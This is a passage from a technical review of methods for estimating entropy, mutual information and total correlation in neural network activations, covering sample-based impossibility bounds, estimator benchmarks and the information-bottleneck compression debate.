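Subtracting a small margin from the count-based entropy estimate gives a valid lower bound for every discrete distribution. *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions* (Antos and Kontoyiannis, 2001) shows that the estimate's average never exceeds the true entropy and that the estimate is rarely far from that average. If a billion samples are all different, the estimate is ln 10⁹ ≈ 20.7 nats and the margin is about 0.002 nats at 99% confidence. No method can reliably certify more than 46.7 nats, so this simple bound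 is within a factor of about 2.3 of the ceiling.

Samples alone cannot establish any finite lower bound on differential entropy. Each point in the random list can be replaced by a tiny ball with its own density, and shrinking the balls makes the differential entropy arbitrarily negative. Adding independent noise with a known distribution removes this problem, because the noisy vector has at least the entropy of the noise. Even then, without further assumptions, samples cannot establish a lower bound more than about ln(kN²) above the noise entropy.

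*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses known Gaussian noise to obtain a lower confidence bound on the entropy of images and image features. To keep the bound informative in high dimension, the paper rotates each vector, splits it into low-dimensional blocks and bounds the average entropy of the blocks. This is enough for the paper's purpose of limiting how accurately an attacker could reconstruct training images. It does not give a lower bound on the joint entropy, because if the blocks are dependent, their entropies add up to more than the joint entropy.

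Upper bounds on entropy have no such ceiling. The cross-entropy of any probability model, meaning the average of −ln q(x) on real data, is never below the true entropy in expectation. A researcher can estimate it from samples that played no part in fitting the model. McAllester and Stratos give the margin of error as

F · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where F is the largest loss the model can incur on one sample. For a 2,048-dimensional bf16 activation, mixing 1% of a uniform distribution over all possible codes into the model keeps F to about 22,700 nats. A million held-out activations then determine the model's cross-entropy to within 37 nats at 99% confidence. The true entropy could still be far lower. McAllester and Stratos remark that a large lower bound would amount to proving that no future model, however capable, could predict the data much better.

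### Mutual information and total correlation

The ceiling also applies to lower bounds on mutual information. For discrete variables, I(X;Y) is at most H(X), so any valid lower bound on the mutual information is also a valid lower bound on the entropy. For continuous variables, I(X;Y) is the supremum of the mutual information between binned versions of X and Y, over all ways of binning them, and the same ceiling applies. McAllester and Stratos state that a lower bound with 99% confidence is, with probability at least 96%, no larger than 2 ln N + 5 for N samples, which is 46.4 nats for a billion samples.

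Mutual information with a class label is never very large, since ten equally likely labels carry only 2.3 nats, but an estimate from samples can still miss all of it. Pichler and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a huge number of strips and assign a label to each. The position X of a point determines its label Y, so with ten equally common labels I(X;Y) = ln 10. But if the labels follow no pattern and no two samples fall in the same strip, the data look as if X and Y were independent. A consistent estimator must return nearly zero for independent variables, so it also returns nearly zero here.

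The ceiling depends on the logarithm in the definition of mutual information. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the result to f-mutual information, a family of measures that use other convex functions in place of the logarithm. The ceiling becomes the largest value possible for variables with 2kN² possible values. For the version based on total variation distance, which always lies between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2kN²). This is so close to 1 that it rules out almost nothing, but the measure also barely distinguishes strong dependence from very strong dependence.

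Total correlation between two blocks of coordinates is their mutual information, so the 46-nat ceiling still applies. With n discrete parts, each part has at most the joint entropy H, so total correlation is at most (n − 1)H and the ceiling becomes (n − 1) ln(2kN²). For 2,048 single coordinates and a billion samples, the ceiling is about 95,700 nats. Rounding to bf16 limits total correlation to less than a quarter of this, so the ceiling adds no restriction in this case.

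Samples can certify a large total correlation. Suppose all 2,048 coordinates are copies of one fair bit. A million samples contain only two patterns, all zeros and all ones. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to these two patterns certifies that the joint entropy is at most a few nats. The samples also show that each coordinate's entropy is very close to ln 2. Subtracting the bound on the joint entropy from the sum of the marginal entropies gives a lower bound on the total correlation that is within a few nats of the true value, 1,419 nats.

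The same subtraction works for rounded activations. Subtracting a density model's upper bound on the joint entropy from the sum of lower bounds on the marginal entropies gives a lower bound on total correlation. This bound also holds for the unrounded activations, because rounding cannot increase total correlation. The bound is larger when the model fits better.

Methods that only compare two sets of samples face a stricter limit. For total correlation, the two sets are the real activations and a version with each coordinate shuffled independently across samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) adapts another theorem of McAllester and Stratos to this kind of comparison. A lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that must hold for every pair of distributions cannot exceed ln N when it is computed from N samples of each,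 or 20.7 nats for a billion samples. Subtracting entropies can exceed this limit because it uses the fact that the second distribution is the product of the first one's marginals.

No sample can establish that total correlation is small. The 2,048 bits from the pseudorandom generator have a total correlation of about 1,375 nats, yet a million samples of them look like independent bits, whose total correlation is zero. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) shows that samples can bound many properties of an unknown density with confidence in only one direction. For example, they can establish that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three.

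### Consistency, rate and confidence

These impossibility results coexist with theorems that estimators converge to the true value. The two kinds of theorem concern different properties:

- An estimator is **consistent** if, for each fixed distribution, its error tends to zero as the number of samples grows.
- It has a **guaranteed rate** if one formula in N limits the error for every distribution in a class.
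- It provides a **confidence interval** if the researcher can compute a range from the N samples at hand that contains the true value with a stated probability.

Antos and Kontoyiannis prove that the count-based entropy estimate is consistent for every distribution on a countable set of values. They also prove that no estimator has a guaranteed convergence rate across all these distributions. For any estimator and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes, each time with probability of nearly one half or more.

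Knowing an upper bound on the entropy does not remove this problem. Cohen and colleagues show that if all we know is that the entropy is at most h, for any h above 1, the worst-case expected error of the best estimator stays above a fixed fraction of h at every sample size. For a sample of size N, they compare a variable that always takes the same value with one that departs from it with probability 1/(2N) and then picks among roughly e^(2Nh) other values. The first has zero entropy and the second has at least h/2. About 60% of the time, N samples from the second contain only the common value, as samples from the first always do.

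A popular entropy estimator for a continuous variable X uses the distance Rᵢ from each of N samples to its nearest neighbour. In d dimensions, it averages ln[(N − 1) v Rᵢᵈ] over the samples and adds 0.577, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. *On the Consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko Entropy Estimate* (Devroye and Györfi, 2022) proves, without assuming a smooth density, that if the differential entropy is finite, the expected error tends to zero exactly when the average of ln(‖X‖ + 1) is finite.

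They also give an example in which the estimator fails. The density equals 1 on a series of short intervals whose lengths add up to 1, so the entropy is zero. The intervals lie so far apart, at 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, that the estimate grows without limit. Activations with a bounded range cannot cause this failure. Devroye and Györfi left open whether any estimator is consistent whenever the entropy is finite.

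Consistency does not bound the error of an estimate made from a million activations in 2,048 dimensions. For Lipschitz densities on a cube, the known error bound for the nearest-neighbour estimator contains the factor N^(−1/(d+1)), which is still 0.99 at a billion samples. A stable estimate is not evidence of convergence either, because many estimates would stay at 1,420 nats if the number of pseudorandom samples doubled, and they would still be wrong by at least 1,375 nats.

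The impossibility theorems concern guarantees that must hold for the worst distribution, so an estimator without a guarantee can still be accurate if its assumptions suit the data. McAllester and Stratos tested a difference of two fitted cross-entropies on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussians with a true mutual information of 106.29 nats. The estimate was 104.18 nats with a Gaussian model and 104.16 with a logistic model, whose shape doesn't match the data. Training used 384,000 samples, and no distribution-free lower bound could reliably exceed 30.7 nats with that many.

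### Assumptions that buy a guarantee

Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the distribution. In a few dimensions, knowing the distribution's range and smoothness is enough. With known Gaussian noise, the error is again proportional to 1/√N, but with a factor that grows exponentially with dimension.

For discrete distributions, Cohen and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the average of (−ln p)^α for some α above 1, and derive an error bound that does not depend on the number of possible values. The bound is useful only when the entropy is small compared with ln N, where N is the number of samples. For an entropy of 1,000 nats and a billion samples, the error bound is at least 96,500 nats with α = 2 and more than 1,000 nats with any other α.

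Estimation is easier if the activations have low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they lie near a surface with few dimensions. On a five-dimensional surface, ten bins per direction give 100,000 cells, which a million samples can fill. On a ten-dimensional surface, they give ten billion cells, which is far too many for a million samples to fill. The researcher would also have to measure the entropy relative to the surface, since the ordinary differential entropy of points on it is minus infinity.

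The strongest assumption is that the density belongs to a parametric family, meaning that it follows a formula with a fixed number of unknown parameters. If the activations were exactly Gaussian, a million samples would be enough to estimate the entropy of a 2,048-dimensional vector to within about one nat.

Neural estimators also need assumptions, though less visible ones. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) gives error guarantees for estimators that train a network to tell two distributions apart, but only if the network can closely approximate the ideal function across the whole distribution. That function depends on the unknown densities. The 2018 paper that introduced MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information, claimed a guarantee that needed only a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos found that its proof misapplies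 a standard inequality, and that the corrected number of samples grows exponentially with the range of the network's outputs. Pichler and colleagues add that the MINE paper's approximation results hold for one fixed distribution at a time, so the necessary number of samples depends on the unknown distribution.

A sample can disprove some of these assumptions about the distribution's shape, but it cannot prove any of them. A value outside the supposed range disproves the range, and skewed coordinates disprove a Gaussian. Smoothness is harder to test. Suppose we draw 10¹⁴ points at random from a smooth density, then draw a million samples from that list. These look the same as a million samples drawn directly from the density, except in the 0.5% of cases where a point repeats. Samples that pass every test of smoothness therefore do not establish that the density is smooth. Pichler and colleagues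 write that such properties "cannot be deduced from data, but must result from the model under consideration."

Some of this outside knowledge is available for neural networks. The number format fixes the range of each coordinate and the largest possible entropy, and researchers who add noise know the noise distribution exactly. Smoothness, intrinsic dimension and Gaussian shape remain assumptions because they depend on the input text as well as the network.

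## Tests on synthetic data with known answers

Samples alone guarantee little about an estimate's accuracy, so researchers judge estimators by their errors on synthetic data with a known answer. Nearly all of these tests concern the mutual information between two vectors, X and Y. Extending the results to total correlation requires a further step, which introduces its own errors.

### Building a test

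The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a pair of variables with a formula for the mutual information. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, so a correlation of 0.991 gives 2 nats.
2. Stack independent pairs. Their mutual information adds up, so four pairs give a four-dimensional X and a four-dimensional Y that share 8 nats.
3. Apply one invertible map to X and another to Y. This changes the shape of both marginals but leaves the 8 nats unchanged.

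A simple map for the third step replaces each Gaussian coordinate with its percentile, which makes every coordinate uniform between 0 and 1. A more demanding map is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that can bend Gaussian data into two interlocking crescents.

These maps cannot change the copula, which is the joint distribution of X and Y after each is separately transformed to a fixed distribution, such as a uniform one. The copula contains all the dependence between X and Y, and their mutual information is minus the copula's differential entropy. A test that starts from Gaussians therefore always has a Gaussian copula, even if the samples look far from Gaussian.

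The July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues adds other starting distributions. In one, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus uniform noise between −ε and ε. For ε below ½, their mutual information is ε − ln(2ε) nats. Another multiplies two Gaussian vectors by the same random factor, which produces the heavy tails of a Student's t distribution. The common factor makes even uncorrelated coordinates dependent. With one degree of freedom, two such coordinates have a mutual information of 0.22 nats. The coordinates of an activation vector can depend on one another in the same way if the vector's length varies from token to token.

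Foresti and colleagues call this family of tests copula-first. Their second family, marginals-first, starts from real images and adds a known dependence. One test draws a digit from 0 to 9 at random, then picks two images of that digit from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. If the digit can be determined from each image and the images are otherwise independent, their mutual information is exactly ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Another test draws two correlated brightness levels with a known mutual information and uses each level to scale the brightness of one image.

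### Estimators based on nearest neighbours

The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator is the nearest-neighbour estimator of entropy whose consistency Devroye and Györfi studied. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, derive it as follows:

1. Around a sample xᵢ, draw the smallest ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. Let ε(i) be the ball's diameter and pᵢ the probability inside it. For any density, the average of ln pᵢ is ψ(k) − ψ(N), where N is the number of samples and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers.
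2. Assume that the density is constant inside the ball. Then pᵢ ≈ c · ε(i)ᵈ · p(xᵢ), where d is the dimension and c is the volume of a ball of diameter 1.
3. Solve for ln p(xᵢ), average over all samples and change the sign.

The result is

ĥ(X) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln c + (d/N) Σ ln ε(i).

Only the second step is an approximation, but it is a poor one in high dimension. In two dimensions, a cube with one millionth of the volume of a larger cube has sides 0.1% as long. In 2,048 dimensions, its sides are 99.3% as long, so the approximation would require the density to be constant across almost the entire larger cube. The factor d also magnifies errors, so in 2,048 dimensions, distances that are 1% too long add 20 nats to the estimate.

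One could estimate mutual information by subtracting three such entropies. But neighbours in the joint space lie farther away than neighbours in X or Y alone, so the three errors differ and do not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues avoid much of this problem with an estimator now called KSG, after their initials. It uses the same distance for all three entropies. For each sample, it finds the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y. It then counts the samples that lie closer than this in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The terms with distances and volumes cancel, which leaves

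Î(X;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

If X and Y depend strongly on each other, few samples are close in one without being close in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is large. For independent variables, Kraskov and colleagues found an average estimate of zero in every case they tried, but they had no proof that this always holds.

The estimate also cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), because each count includes all the closer neighbours. With k = 1 and 100,000 samples, this limit is 11.1 nats.

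### Estimators based on classifiers

A second class of estimator never computes a density. It trains a network T, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs (x, y) from shuffled pairs, in which each x gets the y of some other sample. Three common versions differ in the quantity that training maximizes. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, give them in this form:

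| Estimator | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| MINE (mutual information neural estimation) | mean of T on real pairs − ln(mean of e^T on shuffled pairs) |
| NWJ (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) | mean of T on real pairs − mean of e^(T−1) on shuffled pairs |
| InfoNCE | mean over a batch of K real pairs of ln[e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) ÷ (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)] |

For MINE, the ideal critic is T(x,y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]. For the two Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8, the mean of T on real pairs is 0.51 and the mean of e^T on shuffled pairs is exactly 1, so MINE returns the true value of 0.51 nats.

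The InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of pairs in a batch. It averages the logarithm of a fraction whose denominator is the mean of K positive terms. One of those terms is the numerator, so the fraction is at most K. A batch of 512 pairs therefore limits the estimate to 6.24 nats.

MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but they need an accurate mean of e^T on shuffled pairs. With the ideal critic, that mean depends largely on shuffled pairs that happen to resemble real ones. These occur roughly once in e^I pairs, where I is the mutual information, which is one in 22,000 at 10 nats and one in 10^55 at 128 nats. If the sample contains none, a flexible critic can raise its score without limit by giving real pairs ever larger outputs. In practice, estimates can be far too high on small samples, and on large samples they tend to stop well short of a large true value.

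### Estimators based on diffusion

Diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. MINDE (mutual information neural diffusion estimation) uses them to measure dependence:

1. Add Gaussian noise to X in gradually increasing amounts.
2. At every noise level, train a network to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy vector. The network can learn this by predicting the noise, so training never requires the density itself.
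3. Train the network both with Y as an extra input and without it.
4. Integrate the squared difference between the two scores over all noise levels:

I(X;Y) = ∫ ½ g(t)² · average of ‖s(xₜ, t, y) − s(xₜ, t)‖² dt.

Here xₜ is the noisy vector, s is the score and g(t) sets how fast the noise grows. If Y carries no information about X, the two scores are the same and the integral is zero.

For the Gaussian pair with g = 1, the average squared difference is 1/(0.36 + t) − 1/(1 + t) when the added noise has variance t. Half its integral over t from zero to infinity is −½ ln 0.36 ≈ 0.51 nats, which matches the earlier value.

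This version is called MINDE-C because it learns a conditional score. MINDE-J adds noise to X and Y together and learns their joint score. InfoBridge, a related method, compares two random processes, one starting from the joint distribution and the other from the product of the marginals. It integrates the squared difference between their drifts (average velocities) and divides by 2ε, where ε here is the noise strength. According to Foresti and colleagues, InfoBridge's formula is exact, so all its error comes from the learned drifts. They did not include InfoBridge in their tests.

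Diffusion estimators do not have InfoNCE's ceiling, but they miss very fine structure because training has to start at some small noise level and the integral omits everything below it. In an example from Foresti and colleagues, two Gaussians with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share 10.0 nats, but only 5.8 nats remain if the integral starts at a noise variance of 10⁻⁵ in X. The score also becomes harder to learn as dependence grows, because its steepness increases roughly as e^(2I) for a single pair, which is about 55 at 2 nats and almost 500 million at 10 nats. Many weakly dependent pairs are therefore much easier for a diffusion model than one strongly dependent pair with the same total mutual information.

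### Results of the 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues tested KSG, MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE, the two versions of MINDE, and WKL. WKL calculates mutual information from three entropies, each estimated with a weighted version of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator. One experiment used 100,000 samples and raised the dimension from 1 to 64, with 2 nats of mutual information per dimension. The table gives average estimates over ten runs, in nats.

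| Distribution | Dimensions of X and of Y | True value | KSG | WKL | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE-C | MINDE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Correlated normal | 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 8.23 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 | 7.82 |
| Correlated normal | 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 24.98 | 9.81 | 6.05 | 6.24 | 31.00 | 31.81 |
| Correlated normal | 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 60.73 | 9.51 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 99.58 | 103.14 |
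| Correlated uniform | 64 | 128 | 4.50 | 10.06 | 9.21 | 5.87 | 6.24 | 50.08 | 30.91 |
| Smoothed uniform | 64 | 128 | 8.76 | 24.87 | 9.77 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 82.42 | 34.37 |
| Log-gamma-exponential | 64 | 128 | 9.31 | 138.08 | 9.40 | 5.36 | 6.24 | 71.67 | 287.51 |

On the correlated normal in one dimension, every estimator except InfoNCE comes within 0.03 nats of the true value. At 64 dimensions, where the true value is 128 nats, the classifiers and KSG return less than 10. InfoNCE stops at 6.24 nats, which is ln 512. The KSG estimate falls from 8.14 nats at 16 dimensions to 4.95 at 64, even though the true value rises.

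WKL and MINDE give much larger values. Their estimates are not certified lower bounds, so they can exceed the ln N ceiling on such bounds, but they can also overshoot the true value. On the long-tailed log-gamma-exponential distribution, MINDE-J returned 288 nats, more than twice the true value. WKL came close to the true value there, but probably by luck, since its results on the correlated normal at 64 dimensions had a standard deviation of 24 nats between runs.

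The comparison between the correlated normal and the correlated uniform is especially relevant to activations. The two distributions have the same copula and the same mutual information, and differ only in each coordinate's distribution, but MINDE-C estimates 100 nats for one and 50 for the other. Foresti and colleagues attribute the difference to the sharp edges of the uniform distribution, where the score changes abruptly. A larger network might narrow the gap, since the network they used in these tests had only about 11,000 parameters.

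A second experiment varied the number of samples for four-dimensional correlated normal vectors that share 8 nats:

| Samples | KSG | WKL | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C | MINDE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.35 | 8.35 | 6.22 | 5.09 | 360.22 | 46.75 |
| 1,000 | 5.16 | 8.62 | 6.71 | 5.80 | 28.90 | 14.27 |
| 10,000 | 6.55 | 8.44 | 6.76 | 5.94 | 8.12 | 8.05 |
| 100,000 | 7.38 | 8.23 | 6.66 | 5.95 | 7.81 | 7.82 |

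MINDE needs about 10,000 samples even in this easy case, and with fewer it reports dependence that does not exist. MINE's estimate barely changes between 1,000 and 100,000 samples and stays more than a nat too low.

In one to three dimensions, with 10,000 samples, the neighbour methods are often the most accurate, and they need little compute. On the log-gamma-exponential distribution with a true value of 5 nats, the average error was 0.08 nats for WKL and 0.11 for KSG, compared with 0.50 for MINE and 0.85 for MINDE-C. All methods had large errors when the true value was 10 nats. On the correlated normal, these ranged from 1.94 nats for MINDE-J to 4.59 for NWJ.

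Foresti and colleagues suggest that rounding contributes to this. A correlation within 10⁻⁶ of 1, roughly the limit of single precision, corresponds to only 6.56 nats. Sampling error in the correlation would not have the same effect, because it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. If the data are known to be Gaussian, it adds an error of only about 1/√N nats.

Invertible maps made the tests much harder. When the true value was 5 nats, bending the Gaussians into crescents raised KSG's error from 0.83 to 2.35 nats and MINE's from 0.30 to 2.43. MINDE-J had the smallest error on the crescents, 0.96 nats.

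The ranking changed again on the image tests. On pairs of MNIST images that share a digit, MINE was off by 0.40 nats out of 2.3 and MINDE-C by 0.51. On brightness levels that share 5 nats, MINE was off by 2.30 and MINDE-C by 0.93. KSG, WKL and InfoNCE did not finish within the time limit on either test.

Foresti and colleagues also paired photographs of the same class from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The classifiers failed completely on the uncompressed images. But when a trained network first reduced each image to a vector of 16 numbers, KSG was accurate to 0.01 nats and MINE to 0.02. WKL's error equalled the true value every time, as if it had always returned zero. With vectors of 512 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were accurate to 0.05 nats, KSG did not finish in the time allowed, and MINDE became numerically unstable.

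In these tests, no class of estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods work well in a few dimensions, while diffusion methods work well when the dimension is high and the mutual information is large, if there are many samples. Classifiers work well when the mutual information is small and a good representation is available. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing roughly how large the mutual information is, which is what the researcher is trying to estimate.

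### Estimators that assume simple structure

The CIFAR-10 result favours compressing the data before measuring it. In 2024, Gowri and colleagues built an estimator that does this, called latent mutual information. It trains a network to compress X and Y into a few dimensions each, keeping as much of their mutual information as possible, and then applies KSG to the compressed vectors. The method assumes that the dependence between X and Y has a low-dimensional structure. Compression can only reduce the true mutual information, so the method loses any dependence spread over many dimensions.

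Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, make the assumption about the copula instead. They train one normalizing flow on X and another on Y, which turns each into a standard Gaussian, and then convert every coordinate to its percentile, leaving only the copula. They fit the copula with a mixture of Gaussian copulas, doubling the number of components until the fit to held-out data stops improving. Their estimate of the mutual information is the average log density of the fitted copula. The flows can be as flexible as the marginals require, while the model of the dependence stays simple. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent if the flows can represent any marginals and the mixture has enough components.

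In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, from 16 families of distributions. Each dataset had 10 to 500 samples with 2 to 32 dimensions. They then trained a network to predict the mutual information from a whole dataset. A second version outputs quantiles, which give a range of plausible values.

The MIST paper compares MIST with existing methods on 2,340 new datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error, in nats, for datasets of 300 to 500 samples. Some datasets came from families used to train MIST, and the rest came from new families.

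| Estimator | Families that MIST had seen | New families |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Vector copula | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| MINDE | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| KSG | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Latent mutual information | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| InfoNCE | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| MINE | 346 | 182 |

Samples this small put the trained estimators at a disadvantage, and MINE's errors show how badly a critic can overfit. The vector copula method also failed on nearly half of the datasets with 10 to 100 samples, because its estimated covariance matrix could not be inverted.

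MIST has the lowest error in both columns, but its error is six times as large on new families. The new families came from the same software library as the training data, so they are probably closer to it than real activations would be. Gritsai and colleagues report that MIST cannot predict values beyond the range in its training data, and they recommend first projecting larger vectors to fewer than 32 dimensions. They also offer a dataset's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation as a warning sign, since it has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the error.

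### From mutual information to total correlation

Cheng and colleagues turn any of these methods into an estimator of total correlation by splitting it into a chain:

TC(X₁; …; Xₙ) = I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁, X₂; X₃) + … + I(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁; Xₙ).

Each term measures how much the next coordinate depends on all the earlier ones. In the example of two coin flips and a third bit that records whether they differ, the first term is zero and the second is ln 2, so the total correlation is ln 2. The identity is exact and holds for any order of the coordinates.

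The coordinates can also form a tree. One splits them in half, measures the mutual information between the halves, and repeats this within each half. A tree has n − 1 terms, like the chain.

Cheng and colleagues tested both the tree and the chain on four-dimensional Gaussians with total correlations from 2 to 10 nats. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE did better with the tree, which gives them two vectors of similar size. CLUB did better with the chain, because it learns the conditional distribution of one vector given the other, and a single coordinate is easier to predict. Four coordinates require only three mutual information terms, so these tests show little about how errors accumulate over thousands of terms.

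Estimating the total for a 2,048-dimensional activation requires summing 2,047 terms. If each term has an independent random error of 0.02 nats, the total is off by about 0.9 nats, because most of the errors cancel. If every term is instead 0.02 nats too low, which was MINE's bias on a single Gaussian pair, the total is about 41 nats too low. Systematic errors are more likely, since every term uses the same method and samples.

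Terms close to zero are also a problem. MINDE integrates a square, so its estimate is never negative, and any error on independent variables makes the estimate too large. In the benchmark, MINDE-C's average error on independent uniform variables was 0.06 nats. Over 2,047 terms, errors of that size would add up to an estimated total correlation of 123 nats for independent coordinates.

The arrangement of the terms can matter even more. Suppose the 2,048 coordinates form 1,024 independent pairs that share 2 nats each, so the total correlation is 2,048 nats. If the first split of the tree separates the members of every pair, one term contains all 2,048 nats and the others are zero. InfoNCE with batches of 512 would return at most 6.24 nats for that term. If the tree keeps each pair together until the last split, there are 1,024 terms of 2 nats. At the benchmark's average of 1.80 nats per pair,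 the estimated total would be 1,843 nats. Without knowing the structure in advance, a researcher cannot tell which split is better, but a large difference between two arrangements would prove that at least one estimate is wrong.

Training a separate estimator for each of the 2,047 terms would also take two weeks for a single layer, at ten minutes per term. The later terms involve vectors with up to 2,047 dimensions, but the benchmark's distributions with known formulas have at most 64.

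Two methods estimate total correlation in one step. Kraskov and colleagues extend KSG to m variables, which gives

ψ(k) + (m − 1) ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + … + ψ(n_m + 1)].

For each sample, nᵢ is the number of other samples whose difference from it in coordinate i is smaller than the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space. The distance between two samples is now their largest difference in any coordinate. For a million samples with 2,048 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, even the nearest neighbour typically differs by more than 3.5 standard deviations in some coordinate. The counts therefore include almost every sample, and they would hardly change if the coordinates depended on each other at a finer scale.

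The other method extends MINE. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, show that

TC ≥ mean of T on real samples − ln(mean of e^T on shuffled samples),

where a shuffled sample takes each of its parts from a different real sample. This needs one critic instead of thousands. But it also puts the entire total correlation into a single comparison, so for 500 nats the second mean would require around 10^217 shuffled samples. Yu and colleagues use the bound as a training objective for classifiers that combine sound, images and labels. For that purpose, it only has to point training in a useful direction, and its absolute value matters much less.

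### Applying the results to activations

Agreement between estimators is a poor substitute for a known answer. On the 64-dimensional correlated normal, where the true value was 128 nats, InfoNCE, NWJ and KSG returned 6.24, 5.84 and 4.95 nats. Without the known answer, agreement to within 1.3 nats among three different methods would look like strong evidence for a value near 6.

A researcher cannot use an estimator's error on the benchmark to correct its estimates for activations. MINDE-C's estimate was 78% of the true mutual information for one distribution and 39% for another with the same copula. The right correction for an activation would depend on the shape of its distribution, including the parts that samples do not reveal.

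The test with 512-dimensional CIFAR-10 vectors is the closest to real activations, because a trained network produced those vectors. But the only dependence between them comes from the class label that Foresti and colleagues added, and it is at most 2.3 nats. Good results on this test suggest that classifiers can find a small, simple dependence in realistic vectors. The dependence among the coordinates of one activation may be hundreds of times larger and have a different form.

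Researchers can also run some tests on the activations themselves. Shuffling each coordinate independently across samples keeps all the marginals and makes the true total correlation zero, so any nonzero estimate is an error. Adding independent noise to X should never increase its mutual information with Y (data processing), and joining two independent copies of a dataset side by side should double the mutual information (additivity). Gritsai and colleagues ran tests of this kind on MIST, which roughly passed the independence test but failed the data-processing and additivity tests. Failing such a test disqualifies an estimator, but passing them all is weak evidence of accuracy because an estimator that always returned zero would also pass.

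A more realistic test would fit a generative model to the activations, draw samples from it and calculate the true value from its density. The samples would have the same number of dimensions as the activations and roughly the same marginals. However, the true value would be for the model's distribution rather than the activations', and the samples would lack any dependence the model failed to learn.

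## Measurements on small networks: the dispute over compression

Between 2017 and 2023, several research groups measured how much information a network's layers hold about its input as the network trains. They disagreed about whether this information falls, even when they studied nearly identical networks. The exact value is infinite or constant in a deterministic network, so each group had to choose bins or noise to get a value that changed during training, and that choice often determined the result.

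### The original experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training has two phases. A layer T first gains information about the label Y, then loses information about the input X over a much longer period. They called this loss compression and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. Researchers later made the same two-phase claim about language models.

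Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. It had to sort 12-bit strings into two classes, with all 4,096 strings equally likely. Every layer except the last used tanh, which limits a neuron's output to between −1 and 1.

To measure I(X;T), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and described a layer's state by the list of its neurons' bin labels. They ran all 4,096 inputs through the network, so the binned information had no sampling error, and the choice of bins was the only arbitrary part of the measurement.

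Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and plotted each layer's information about the input, I(X;T), against its information about the label, I(T;Y). When they trained on 85% of the inputs, the layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input for thousands more.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient became smaller than its variation between batches. They argued that the weights then drifted at random among settings with low training error, and that this drift erased details of the input. They said the finding still needed to be verified on larger problems.

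### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and reproduced the compression. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in every layer except the last. ReLU has no upper limit, so they placed 100 equal bins between the minimum and the largest activation that occurred at any point in training. With these bins, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalized well.

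They explained the difference with a single hidden neuron, T = tanh(wX), where X is a standard Gaussian. With 30 equal bins, the information depends on the weight w as follows:

| Weight w | Binned I(X;T), in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 |

When w is small, all the activations lie near zero and share a few bins. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30. When w is large, tanh pushes nearly all of them close to −1 or 1, so they fall into the two end bins and the binned information approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If a tanh network starts with small weights and ends with large ones, its binned information therefore rises and then falls, as it does down the table. This looks like fitting followed by compression, even though the exact information is infinite in every row.

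For a ReLU neuron with fixed-width bins, the information keeps rising instead, because positive outputs spread over more bins as w grows.

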